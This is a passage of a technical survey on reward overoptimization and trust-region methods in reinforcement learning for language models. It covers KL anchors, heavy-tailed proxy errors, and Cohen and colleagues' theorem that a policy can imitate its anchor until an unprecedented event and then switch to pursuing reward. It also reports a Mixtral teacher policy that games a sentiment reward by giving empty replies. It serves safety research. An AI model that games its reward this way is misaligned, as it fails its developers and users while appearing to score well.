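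Using the bound requires estimating r from the anchor's behavior. A disaster with probability 10⁻⁹ won't appear in any realistic sample, so the estimate would be the same whether or not it was possible.

The divergence in the theorem compares the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps usually counting for less. It therefore reflects differences in the states they reach as well as in the actions they take. Laidlaw and colleagues show why the states matter with a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the anchor at every decision, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. They also prove that, for almost any way of measuring differences in actions, penalizing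 those differences alone can't give a general guarantee like the one above.

In the experiments, applying the penalty to states as well as actions made a large difference. In the glucose simulator, the anchor's true reward was −72.6 thousand. The best KL penalty on actions alone did not improve on this, giving −73.4 thousand, while a KL penalty on states and actions gave −48.9 thousand. Switching that penalty to chi-squared gave −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand from training on the true reward. Most of the benefit therefore came from including states rather than from switching to chi-squared. In the epidemic simulator, a KL penalty on states did best. Chi-squared had a clear advantage in a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. These results use the best penalty coefficient for each measure, and finding it required knowing the true reward.

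Differences in occupancy are harder to measure than differences between actions. No simple formula gives the divergence, so the experimenters trained another network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart and estimated the divergence from its output. The two kinds of measure are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools. In the single-response case, the score rose from 16.37 to 16.94 with chi-squared divergence and to 16.81 with KL divergence. The difference between the two results is small given the variation between runs.

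*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework. It uses robust optimization, which means searching for a policy that does well in the worst case among a set of possibilities.

### Heavy-tailed errors

KL divergence can fail more severely when the proxy occasionally gives enormous scores. A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the anchor's proxy rewards have such a tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the anchor.

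Suppose a response from the anchor scores above x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Scores above 1,000 have probability 10⁻⁹ and average 1,500. As before, raising their probability to 1% takes 0.15 nats and adds about 15 to the average score. Scores above one million have probability 10⁻¹⁸ and average 1.5 million. Raising their probability to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 but takes only 0.0003 nats. The same gain takes even fewer nats further into the tail.

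If those extreme scores are errors, the policy's true reward ends up no better than the anchor's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although in their theorem the true reward doesn't fall far below the anchor's. The theorem assumes that the true reward has light tails, so it doesn't cover rare but enormous disasters, where even a small KL divergence can allow a large expected loss. Quantilizing doesn't make a proxy with these errors useful either. Under slightly stronger assumptions, if a policy accepts only scores above a threshold, its true reward falls back to the anchor's average as the threshold rises.

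If the errors instead have light tails and are independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no maximum.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. They scored thousands of random sequences and 16,000 sequences from a chat model, and most of the distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They could search only a tiny share of possible sequences, so the models might have heavier tails than the tests showed.

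Light tails don't prevent overoptimization. In the earlier example of responses A, B and C, the rewards were bounded, but the bad response had the highest proxy score, so the error depended on the response's true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence causes overoptimization in language models. Bounding the proxy rules out the heavy-tailed failure but can introduce another error. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to account for profits and losses beyond the cap.

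### Finding an anchor to trust

All these limits are relative to the anchor, so they offer little protection if the anchor already does harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is probably fine even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple, but someone still has to find a heap that is mostly good.

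One option is to define the permitted region by the data that trained the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model that predicts the next token in that data. A response counts as unsupported if it contains any token that is impossible at that point according to the model. The proxy reward model agreed with a stronger reward model on 75.91% of comparisons involving supported responses, but on only 58.10% of those involving unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. The training method assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged.

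This permits large changes wherever the proxy is fairly reliable, which a KL penalty doesn't. But it doesn't limit how much more likely a supported response can become. Responses inside the boundary can also still be harmful, because the boundary only marks where the reward model has data.

The more common choice is a model trained to imitate people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking a language model to describe how a good person would carry out a task. A single answer should be about as safe and as capable as a typical person's. Taking the best of many answers makes the output more capable but also selects for answers in which the model imitates a less typical author. The model might play a brilliant biologist whose invention has terrible side effects, or a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. The selection also takes a lot of compute, since a 0.01-quantilizer needs about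 100 samples for each answer it returns. A commenter replied that the statistical trade-off probably matters less than whether the training distribution was safe.

### Why closeness to an imitator is not closeness to a person

Even if the people are entirely trustworthy, a model that imitates them may not be. Suppose a person never deletes a customer's files, and a model trained to imitate that person gives deletion a probability of 1%. Training a model to predict someone's behavior minimizes KL(person || imitator). Here that divergence is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator is excellent by that measure.

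Now suppose the new policy is identical to the imitator. KL(new || imitator) is zero, but KL(new || person) is infinite, because the new policy sometimes does what the person never would. Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees for ordinary distances that two points close to a third are also close to each other. A small divergence from the imitator therefore doesn't imply a small divergence from the person.

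Changing the measure of distance doesn't solve this. A 0.1-quantilizer anchored to the same imitator could delete files 10% of the time. This would satisfy the ratio limit relative to the imitator, even though the person never deletes them.

### The theorem on unprecedented events

An imitator is least certain about situations it has never seen, and a reward-seeking policy can exploit that uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about this for an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction. This method considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives a program of length L bits a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ. It then updates the weights with Bayes' rule and averages the programs' predictions.

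For any program that has predicted the person's actions so far, there is a longer version that acts the same way until some event happens for the first time, and from then on pursues nearly the highest possible reward. If the extra instructions take D bits, the longer program starts with 2⁻ᴰ times the weight of the original. Before the event, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between their weights.

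The same argument applies to every program the imitator considers. When the event happens, the programs that switch to pursuing reward hold at least 2⁻ᴰ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2⁻ᴰ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at most D · log 2, or about 0.69D nats. If D is 100 bits, the bound is about 69 nats in total, however long the policy runs after the event.

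D is small when both the event and the reward are easy to describe. "Add up the rewards received" is a short instruction, and a simple event that hasn't happened yet also has a short description. The policy can behave exactly like the imitator until the event, which uses none of its KL budget, and then use the whole budget on the switch. The people whose actions trained the imitator might never behave that way, but they have never shown what they would do after this event.

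More training data helps very little. As more events occur in the data, the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No one can run Solomonoff induction, and language models only loosely resemble it. The theorem also doesn't rule out that a tight enough KL budget would prevent the switch. But that budget has to cover an agent's whole lifetime, and a per-response limit that seems strict can add up to far more than 69 nats over thousands of responses.

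### A language model that learned to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher talking to a student. The base model of Mixtral-8x7B, a 2023 language model, wrote the student's lines and served as the anchor for the teacher. After each student reply, the policy received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

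The experimenters first tried a fixed penalty for each token, but it was either too weak to restrain the policy once it found a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the policy learned nothing. They then designed the policy so it could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They ran three experiments at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the four because the policy hadn't learned to earn much reward.

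The trained teachers often gave empty responses. The student then tended to reply with silence too, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The policy used most of its divergence budget on the first few empty responses. After that, the base model also assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into each conversation.

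GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts from the teachers. It judged the base model better than the 10-nat policy in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy in 88.7%, and it judged the 10-nat policy better than the 20-nat policy in 82.3%. The lower budget damaged the teacher considerably, and the higher budget damaged it more.

Doubling the length of the conversation without changing the budget halved the average divergence per token, but the teacher gave empty responses about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend thinking about total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

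They also argue that the policy was further from human behavior than from the base model. If a policy always produces one particular pattern and is 10 nats from the base model, the base model produces that pattern in about one in 22,000 conversations. They doubt that a teacher repeatedly responds to a student's remarks with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. Their guess is plausible, but nobody counted such conversations in the training data.

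The experiment produced a bad teacher but not a catastrophe, and it supports only part of the theory. It shows that a policy can use a small budget to switch the base model into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. It doesn't test whether reward-seeking behavior is itself simple, because empty replies are simple for other reasons.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the anchor with a more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, rather than averaging the models' predictions. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

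Suppose three models of a person remain plausible. They assign probabilities of 0.20, 0.05 and 0 to "send the email", and 0.80, 0.95 and 1 to "wait". The cautious imitator never sends the email, waits with probability 0.80 and asks for help with probability 0.20. If the third model is correct, the imitator has avoided something the person would never do, without having to identify the correct model.

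The proof that this fixes the problem takes one line. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

KL(new || person) ≤ KL(new || cautious imitator)

Limiting divergence from the imitator now also limits divergence from the person. Anything the person would never do has probability zero under the imitator, and therefore under every policy with a finite KL divergence from it. But a limit on KL divergence still allows a policy to raise the probability of an action from 10⁻⁹ to 1% if the person really does have a one-in-a-billion chance of taking it.

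The guarantee depends on keeping the correct model on the list. The imitator ranks the models by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. To keep the correct model at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, α must be smaller than δ times that model's prior weight. For a failure chance of 1% and a prior weight of one in a million, α must be below 10⁻⁸. A smaller α keeps more models on the list, which causes more disagreement and more requests for help.

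Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that these requests become rarer, in the sense that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum over infinitely many steps. That still permits many requests. For example, a probability of t⁻⁰·⁴ at step t satisfies the theorem and produces about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. They also show that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in control the whole time, its probability has an upper bound when the imitator acts instead. This holds even though the imitator starts out knowing nothing and the environment never resets after a mistake.

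An optimizer anchored to this imitator must be able to decline to act, since sometimes no complete set of actions is close enough to the anchor, and someone must then be available to help. The exact method is also impossible to compute, which is a bigger obstacle. Several separately trained models could replace the list of plausible ones, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. They had no practical version to test.

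Caution also limits how far the policy can surpass the person. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow decently superhuman performance, though well short of the best possible. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter studied a related agent that plans for the worst among plausible models of the world and defers to a human mentor when unsure. They proved that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less. They argue only informally that it would significantly outperform some mentors, and they expect more pessimistic versions to exceed a human mentor modestly.

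## Taking a step that does not make the policy worse

A policy can stay close to its anchor and still be worse than the anchor. Theorems that predate language models give conditions under which a training step cannot lower a policy's average reward. The reward in these theorems is whatever score the developer measures, so the guarantees do not protect against errors in that score. In the earlier example of responses A, B and C, moving 1% of probability from A to C raises the proxy reward by 0.02 and lowers the true reward by 0.01. That step would be an improvement under all the theorems about reward below.

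### Good changes that fail together

Suppose a robot waiter carrying a tray walks or runs down a corridor, then takes a ramp or the stairs. Walking and taking the ramp earns 0. Running or taking the stairs saves time and earns 1, but doing both spills the tray and earns −10. The current policy runs 1% of the time and takes the stairs 1% of the time, and its average reward is 0.019.

An action's advantage is how much more reward it brings than the current policy's average from the same state, if the current policy makes all the later choices. Running has a high advantage because the robot almost always takes the ramp afterward, and the stairs have one because the robot has almost always walked before reaching them. Adding up these advantages predicts that a robot that always runs and always takes the stairs will gain 1.74, but it actually loses 10.02.

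If the robot raises both probabilities by d, its average reward changes by 1.76d − 12d². The first term is the predicted change, and the second is the error in that prediction, which comes from the two changes interacting. With d = 0.05, the average reward rises by 0.058. A small enough step in this direction improves the policy, because the error grows with the square of the step while the predicted gain grows in proportion to the step.

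Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, show that the new policy's gain over the old policy is exactly the sum of the advantages of the new policy's actions, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. But the developer's data come from the states that the old policy visits. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that estimates for one policy carry over to another if the two visit similar states, which similar policies do.

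Errors in the estimates add to the problem. Long tasks usually have a discount factor γ, so a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is roughly 100 steps. Suppose the developer estimates the value of every state to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the new policy always takes the action that looks best. The standard guarantee is that performance falls by no more than 2γ · 0.01/(1−γ) = 1.98, which is more than the whole scale. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that such errors are common with neural networks. It adds a lower-bound guarantee to standard algorithms and reports that the guarantee held in classical control tasks.

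### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's remedy is to use the new behavior only occasionally. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, looks for a proposal, meaning a policy whose actions have high advantages in the states that the current policy visits. The new policy follows the proposal with probability α at each step and the current policy otherwise:

new = (1 − α) · old + α · proposal

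Let A be the proposal's average advantage over the current policy's states, and let ε be the largest size that its average advantage reaches in any one state. Then

gain ≥ [α/(1−γ)] · [A − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1−α))]

The proof uses the probability that the new policy has not yet used the proposal by step t, which is (1−α)ᵗ. If it has not, it reaches the same states as the old policy would, and A is the right estimate. Otherwise the estimate can be wrong by up to 2ε. This is rare when α is small, so the gain outweighs the possible error whenever A is positive.

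If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, the recommended α is (1−γ)A/4 = 0.00025, so the new policy follows the proposal once in 4,000 decisions on average. The guaranteed gain is A²/8 = 0.00125, on a scale where a perfect policy scores at most 1. The true reward can still fall if the average error in the score grows by more than 0.00125 between the two policies.

The algorithm repeats this step until it stops finding proposals with a clear advantage. If each proposal comes within 0.1 of the largest available advantage, the algorithm needs at most 7,200 rounds and, with high probability, improves the policy at every update.

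That improvement applies when the agent starts from a restart distribution, a broad set of states in which the developer can place it. These varied starts expose the agent to situations it would otherwise rarely reach. But an update can reduce performance from the agent's normal starting states, and Kakade and Langford say that no method can, in general, improve performance from both sets of states.

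### The trust-region bound

Each policy in conservative policy iteration is a mixture of all the earlier proposals, which is unwieldy for neural networks. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* extends the guarantee to any new policy. Let L(new) be the old policy's return plus the predicted gain, using the old policy's states, and let ε now be the largest size of any single action's advantage. The bound is

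true return ≥ L(new) − [4εγ/(1−γ)²] · (largest KL(old || new) in any state)

To derive the penalty, let α be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. We can pair their random choices so that they agree with probability at least 1 − α at each step, so the probability that they have disagreed by step t is at most tα. The new policy's average advantage in any state is at most 2αε, because the old policy's is zero and the new policy moves at most a fraction α of the probability. Using the old policy's states instead of the new policy's at step t therefore causes an error of at most 2 · tα · 2αε = 4εα²t. Weighting each step's error by γᵗ and summing gives a total of at most 4εγα²/(1−γ)². The bound follows because α² is at most the KL divergence.

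With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the coefficient is 4 · 0.99/0.01² = 39,600. A predicted gain of 0.1 then guarantees an improvement only if the KL divergence stays below 0.1/39,600, or about 2.5 millionths of a nat, in every state. A policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability could move from 50% to about 50.1%. With these values, the bound cannot guarantee a gain above about 0.13 in one step, because past a certain step size the penalty grows faster than the predicted gain.

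In theory, a developer can repeat this step indefinitely without making the policy worse. When the new policy equals the old one, the right side of the bound equals the old policy's return. The policy that maximizes the right side must therefore do at least as well as the old one, and the same argument applies to the next step. This requires exact advantages in every state, which no one has for a large task.

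The theorem puts the old policy first in the KL divergence, while the penalty on a language model usually puts the new policy first. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that either order works, because the proof relies on total variation, which is the same in either order.

### Larger steps and clipping

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* acknowledges that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. Its practical algorithm instead maximizes the predicted return under a cap on the average KL divergence over states, not the maximum. A cap of 0.01 nats, for example, is about 4,000 times the limit in the calculation above. If the divergence reached 0.01 nats in even one state, the formal penalty would be 396.

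The algorithm still tended to improve steadily on simulated robots and Atari games, and capping the average worked about as well as capping the maximum. The bound assumes that every disagreement between the policies leads to the worst possible outcome, which is rarely true. These experiments support taking larger steps to raise the reward, but they provide little evidence about rare failures.

The average divergence between two policies can be small even when behavior changes completely in a rare state. A state that comes up once in 10,000 visits adds only 0.001 nats to the average if the policy there has moved by 10 nats. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no cap on the average, however small, implies a cap on the maximum.

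PPO's clipping is an even rougher substitute. It only compares the ratio of new to old probabilities for each sampled action with a fixed range, usually about 0.8 to 1.2. This takes almost no computation and doesn't require estimating the full divergence.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes clipping as a noisy estimate of total variation from a single sample. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio of new to old probability is 100 and clipping applies, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and the change can go unclipped, although 19% of the probability has moved.

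Qi and colleagues replace the ratio with an estimate of the divergence. Their method, like PPO, only blocks updates that would push an already distant policy further away. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) notes that their method takes effect only after the policy has left the trust region. Neither method guarantees that the policy stays inside the region, because one large update can move it well outside.

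### Bounds for long responses

A language model usually receives one reward at the end of a response, with no discounting. Setting γ = 1 makes the coefficient in the older bound infinite. Qi and colleagues derive a replacement for a response of T tokens whose reward is never larger than ξ in size:

gain ≥ predicted gain − 2ξT(T−1) · (largest total variation at any token)²

The length of the response now takes the place of 1/(1−γ), and the penalty grows with the square of that length. Li and colleagues calculate that for a response of 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of 0.0001 at each token and a maximum reward of 1, the error could be as large as 1,677. A predicted gain of 0.1 would guarantee an improvement only if the divergence at every token stayed below about six billionths of a nat.

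Li and colleagues prove tighter bounds. One grows with T^1.5 and reduces the figure to 35. Another uses the divergence of the whole response and, with favorable values for it, reduces the figure to 4.1. That is about 400 times smaller than the original but still larger than the entire range of the reward, so the policy could get worse despite a predicted gain of 0.1.

They also found that the old policy is hard to define exactly, because developers often generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two can give different probabilities from identical parameters. Some models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and a rounding difference can change which ones they use. A token's probability can then be 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other, even before any training.

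Li and colleagues propose trust region masking, which discards a whole response if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a limit. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, training became less stable with ordinary clipping but remained stable with masking. The limit in that experiment was 0.05 nats, 500 times the value in the worked example. Masking also can't create the guarantee, because the theorem requires every response the model might give to stay within the limit, in which case there would be nothing to discard. Li and colleagues treat the share of discarded responses as a warning sign that the theorem doesn't apply.

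Changes to early tokens matter more than changes to late ones because they affect more of the response. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that a token's weight in the error bound grows with the number of tokens still to come. In a 1,000-token response, the first token counts 999 times as much as the second to last. Their method sets tighter limits for early tokens and caps the running average of the divergence. If that average must stay below half the limit for a single token, the error bound halves, but it still grows with the square of the response length. The method scored highest on competition mathematics at each model size they tested.

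*EPIC* (2026) removes this error by multiplying the probability ratios of all the tokens up to the current one. This corrects for the states the new policy would reach and gives the exact gain, provided the advantages are exact. But the product can be very noisy when the developer estimates it from samples. For example, if the ratio is 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000.

### What trust regions do in practice

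Even without a usable guarantee, trust regions help keep training from collapsing. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach a perfect score. Algorithms without a trust region collapsed despite very low learning rates. Measuring divergence from recomputed probabilities, instead of the ones that generated the responses, also led to collapse. The method that limited divergence from the original probabilities stayed stable and came close to a perfect score.

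At most 0.5% of the updates made training unstable. These updates were on poorly rewarded responses and had cut a token's probability by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates stabilized training.

Qi and colleagues also found that clipping slows learning by limiting updates to rare tokens. Removing the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made training noticeably more efficient, but it also makes rare disasters harder to limit. Clipping the probability ratio at 1.2 removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a fifth, while a cap on total variation barely restrains rare tokens. A developer who adopts the more efficient rule therefore needs some other protection against rare harmful actions.

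*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that combining clipping with a KL penalty toward the starting model confines the policy to the overlap of two regions, one around the starting model and one around the current policy. This overlap shrinks as the current policy moves away from the starting model. The paper's method instead uses two KL penalties, which together act as one penalty toward a blend of the starting model and the current policy. On a helpfulness task, the average reward rose from 9.07 to 9.52, and a separate judge model preferred the new policy's responses 58.5% of the time. The judge's preference makes it less likely that the policy was only exploiting the reward model, but the comparison did not test for harm.

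### Safety as a constraint

A developer who can measure harm can limit it separately instead of including it in the reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines a cost, such as the number of collisions, and limits its expected total. Each update maximizes the predicted reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit and the average KL(new || old) within δ.

The predicted cost has the same weakness as the predicted reward, since it relies on the states that the old policy visits. The actual cost can therefore exceed the limit, but only by a bounded amount:

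expected cost ≤ limit + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1−γ)²

Here ε_C is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. The square root appears because the average total variation is at most √(δ/2). A similar formula bounds how far the reward can fall in one update, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward improves.

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.01, the bound turns a limit of 5 collisions, counting later ones for less, into 5 + 14 = 19. To keep the excess below 0.1, δ would have to be about half a millionth. The excess need not add up across updates, because the developer measures the current policy's collisions again at each update and applies the same limit. This assumes that the measurement is accurate and that some nearby policy can meet the limit.

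### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

A limit on expected cost treats a policy that always costs 1 the same as one that costs 100 in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead compare the new policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's. Their standard is first-order stochastic dominance, which means the new policy should be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost.

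This would be a strong guarantee, but it is hard to train on, so they relax it. Their method sorts each policy's costs from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. It adds up the gaps at each rank where the new policy has the lower cost and requires the total to reach a set amount, 10 in their experiments.

The relaxed rule can accept a policy that is worse in rare cases. Suppose the reference policy's responses always have a cost of 20, while the new policy's have a cost of 0 in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the rest. The gaps where the new policy has the lower cost add up to 19.8, so it passes, although its worst 1% of responses have 50 times the reference's cost. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds in full only when there are no gaps where the new policy has the higher cost. They also offer versions that give more weight to the highest costs, and one that counted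 only the worst 1% would reject this policy.

They tested the approach on a 3-billion-parameter model, with a cost model trained on human judgments of harmfulness. By that model's scores, 55% of the reference policy's responses were safe. Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the average cost, reached 93%, and the new versions ranged from 88% to 97%. The version that counted only the highest costs did best on safety but won fewer helpfulness comparisons than Safe RLHF.

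The same cost model trained the policies and scored them, so its mistakes might not show up in those percentages. A separate check used GPT-4o-mini to compare responses to adversarial prompts. The version with the best safety score beat Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons, lost in 24.9% and tied in the rest. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

### Improving on a baseline from fixed data

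Sometimes the developer can't try the new policy and has only records of an older one, such as a hospital's records of past treatments. One option is to train without restrictions and then test the finished policy statistically. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes introduced in 2019, instead limits risk during training by copying the older policy, called the baseline, wherever data are scarce.

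The method counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must give that action exactly the baseline's probability. It can redistribute the remaining probability among the other actions according to their estimated returns.

Suppose doctors treating a condition chose treatment A 700 times, B 250 times and C 50 times, and the threshold is 100. The new policy must keep choosing C 5% of the time, as the baseline did, even if those 50 patients did unusually well. If B has better estimated results than A, the policy can choose B the other 95% of the time. A related version lets the policy choose C less often than the baseline, but never more often.

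With high probability, the new policy's return is at least the baseline's minus a margin that is inversely proportional to the square root of the threshold. Raising the threshold from 100 to 400 halves the margin, but forces the new policy to copy the baseline in more situations.

This is a different kind of trust region. It lets the policy change only where there is plenty of evidence, but the change there can be large. It also handles rare disasters better than a KL cap does. If the baseline takes a disastrous action in some state with probability one in a billion, the records will almost certainly contain too few examples to meet the threshold, so the new policy keeps the probability at one in a billion each time it reaches that state. The new policy could still reach that state more often than the baseline did, and would then repeat the baseline's mistakes there more often.

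Counting works when there are few enough states for each to appear many times. In a language model's training data, most combinations of a prompt and a partial response appear only once, so SPIBB would copy the baseline almost everywhere. Applying the idea to language models requires pooling situations that seem similar, and the guarantee then depends on whether they are.

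## Moving the anchor to the improved policy

The simplest way to move the anchor is a hard reset, which copies the current policy into the reference at regular intervals. The anchor can also be a running average of recent policies. Some developers pull the policy partway back toward its starting point after each round. Others use the reference only to correct bad responses, or drop it altogether.

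### Many small steps or one large one

Suppose the reward stays the same and every step reaches the exact solution of the penalized objective. The first step multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and renormalizes. The next step does the same to the result, and so on. After T steps,

policy(y) = first anchor(y) · exp(T · r(y)/β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. Since T · r/β equals r divided by β/T, a single step from the first anchor with coefficient β/T would give the same policy. Ten steps at β = 1 end where one step at β = 0.1 ends. If the coefficient changes between steps, the reciprocals add up, so a step at β = 1 followed by one at β = 0.5 equals a single step at β = 1/3.

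In the example of responses A, B and C, every step uses the same strong penalty, β = 2. The first step raises the true reward from 0.08 to 0.11. The second gives the policy for β = 1, with a true reward of 0.14. After four steps the true reward is down to 0.06, and after eight it is −0.70, with the policy choosing the bad response C 84% of the time.

Resetting the anchor while keeping the reward fixed makes distant policies reachable, but it doesn't keep the policy near the first anchor. A stronger penalty only increases the number of steps needed to reach those distant policies.

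In theory, a developer could skip the resets and use a weaker penalty from the start. But real training approaches the exact solution through many small updates and can get stuck before reaching it.

### Coverage collapse

Huang and colleagues show how this can happen with REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO. They measure coverage by C, the expected number of samples needed to get a best response, averaged over prompts. A higher C means worse coverage. For example, a policy that gives a best response one time in six on every prompt has C = 6.

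In the simplest case, each response has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. REINFORCE then changes the score of response y in proportion to

policy(y) · [r(y) − average reward]

A common response that is slightly better than average can therefore gain more than a rare response that is much better. Suppose the best response earns 1 and has probability 0.1, a good response earns 0.9 and has probability 0.8, and a bad one earns 0 and has probability 0.1. The average reward is 0.82. The best response's score rises in proportion to 0.1 · 0.18 = 0.018, and the good response's score rises in proportion to 0.8 · 0.08 = 0.064. The average reward goes up, but the best response becomes rarer.

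An exact penalized step multiplies the best response's probability by the largest factor. With β = 1, that probability would rise from 10% to 11.6%.

Huang and colleagues prove that this loss can become extreme, and they call the extreme case coverage collapse. For any gap ε of at most 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt, rewards no larger than 1, and a base model with C of at most 6. Before REINFORCE can settle within ε of the maximum reward, C rises to a value exponential in 1/√ε. The number of updates grows at least in proportion to this peak value. The theorem doesn't give the constant in the exponent. If it were 1, the probability of the best response would fall to about one in 22,000 for a gap of 0.01, and to about one in 485 million for a gap of 0.0025.

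The average reward rises throughout the early phase, so a developer watching it would see steady progress and then a long plateau. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause the plateau. Best-of-n sampling from the same base model would do well, because 17 samples contain a best response at least 95% of the time.

A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The policy can come within ε of the maximum reward only if β is roughly as small as ε, and a penalty that weak takes effect too late. With β = 0.01, if a best response has become a million times rarer than under the base model, the penalty raises its effective reward by only 0.01 · log(1,000,000) ≈ 0.14.

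This is a worst-case construction. Huang and colleagues expect the problem to arise in practice because the construction is so simple, but they demonstrate it only in a small simulation. It could help explain why trained models sometimes can no longer solve problems that their base models could, although other causes could produce the same pattern.

### Approximate policy mirror descent

Their remedy is approximate policy mirror descent (APMD), a template that fits several existing algorithms. It starts from the base model and repeats two operations:

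1. Make the current policy the reference. This defines a target, the exact solution of the penalized objective.
2. Train the policy until it is close to the target, then start the next round from the result.

If every round reaches its target exactly, the gap between the maximum average reward and the policy's average reward after T rounds is at most

β · log C / T

where C is the base model's value. The identity for T steps gives a quick proof. After T rounds, the policy maximizes expected reward minus (β/T) · KL(policy || base model). On that objective it must do at least as well as a policy that gives only best responses, in the proportions the base model gives them. If the base model gives a best response with probability p, that comparison policy earns the maximum reward and is log(1/p) nats from the base model. The gap is therefore at most (β/T) · log(1/p). Averaging over prompts gives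 the bound, because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average.

Real training misses each target by some amount, and the errors can build up over the rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap is still at most β · log(2C)/T if, in every round,

KL(new policy || target) ≤ 1 / [64 · C · T² · log(eT)]

where e is the base of natural logarithms. Suppose β = 1 and the developer wants a gap of at most 0.1. A base model with C = 6 needs 25 rounds, each with an error of at most about one millionth of a nat. With C = 1,000, it needs 77 rounds, each with an error of at most half a billionth of a nat.

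Under the same condition, every policy along the way gives best responses at least half as often as the base model does, but the theorem guarantees this only for most prompts (at least 76% with 25 rounds).

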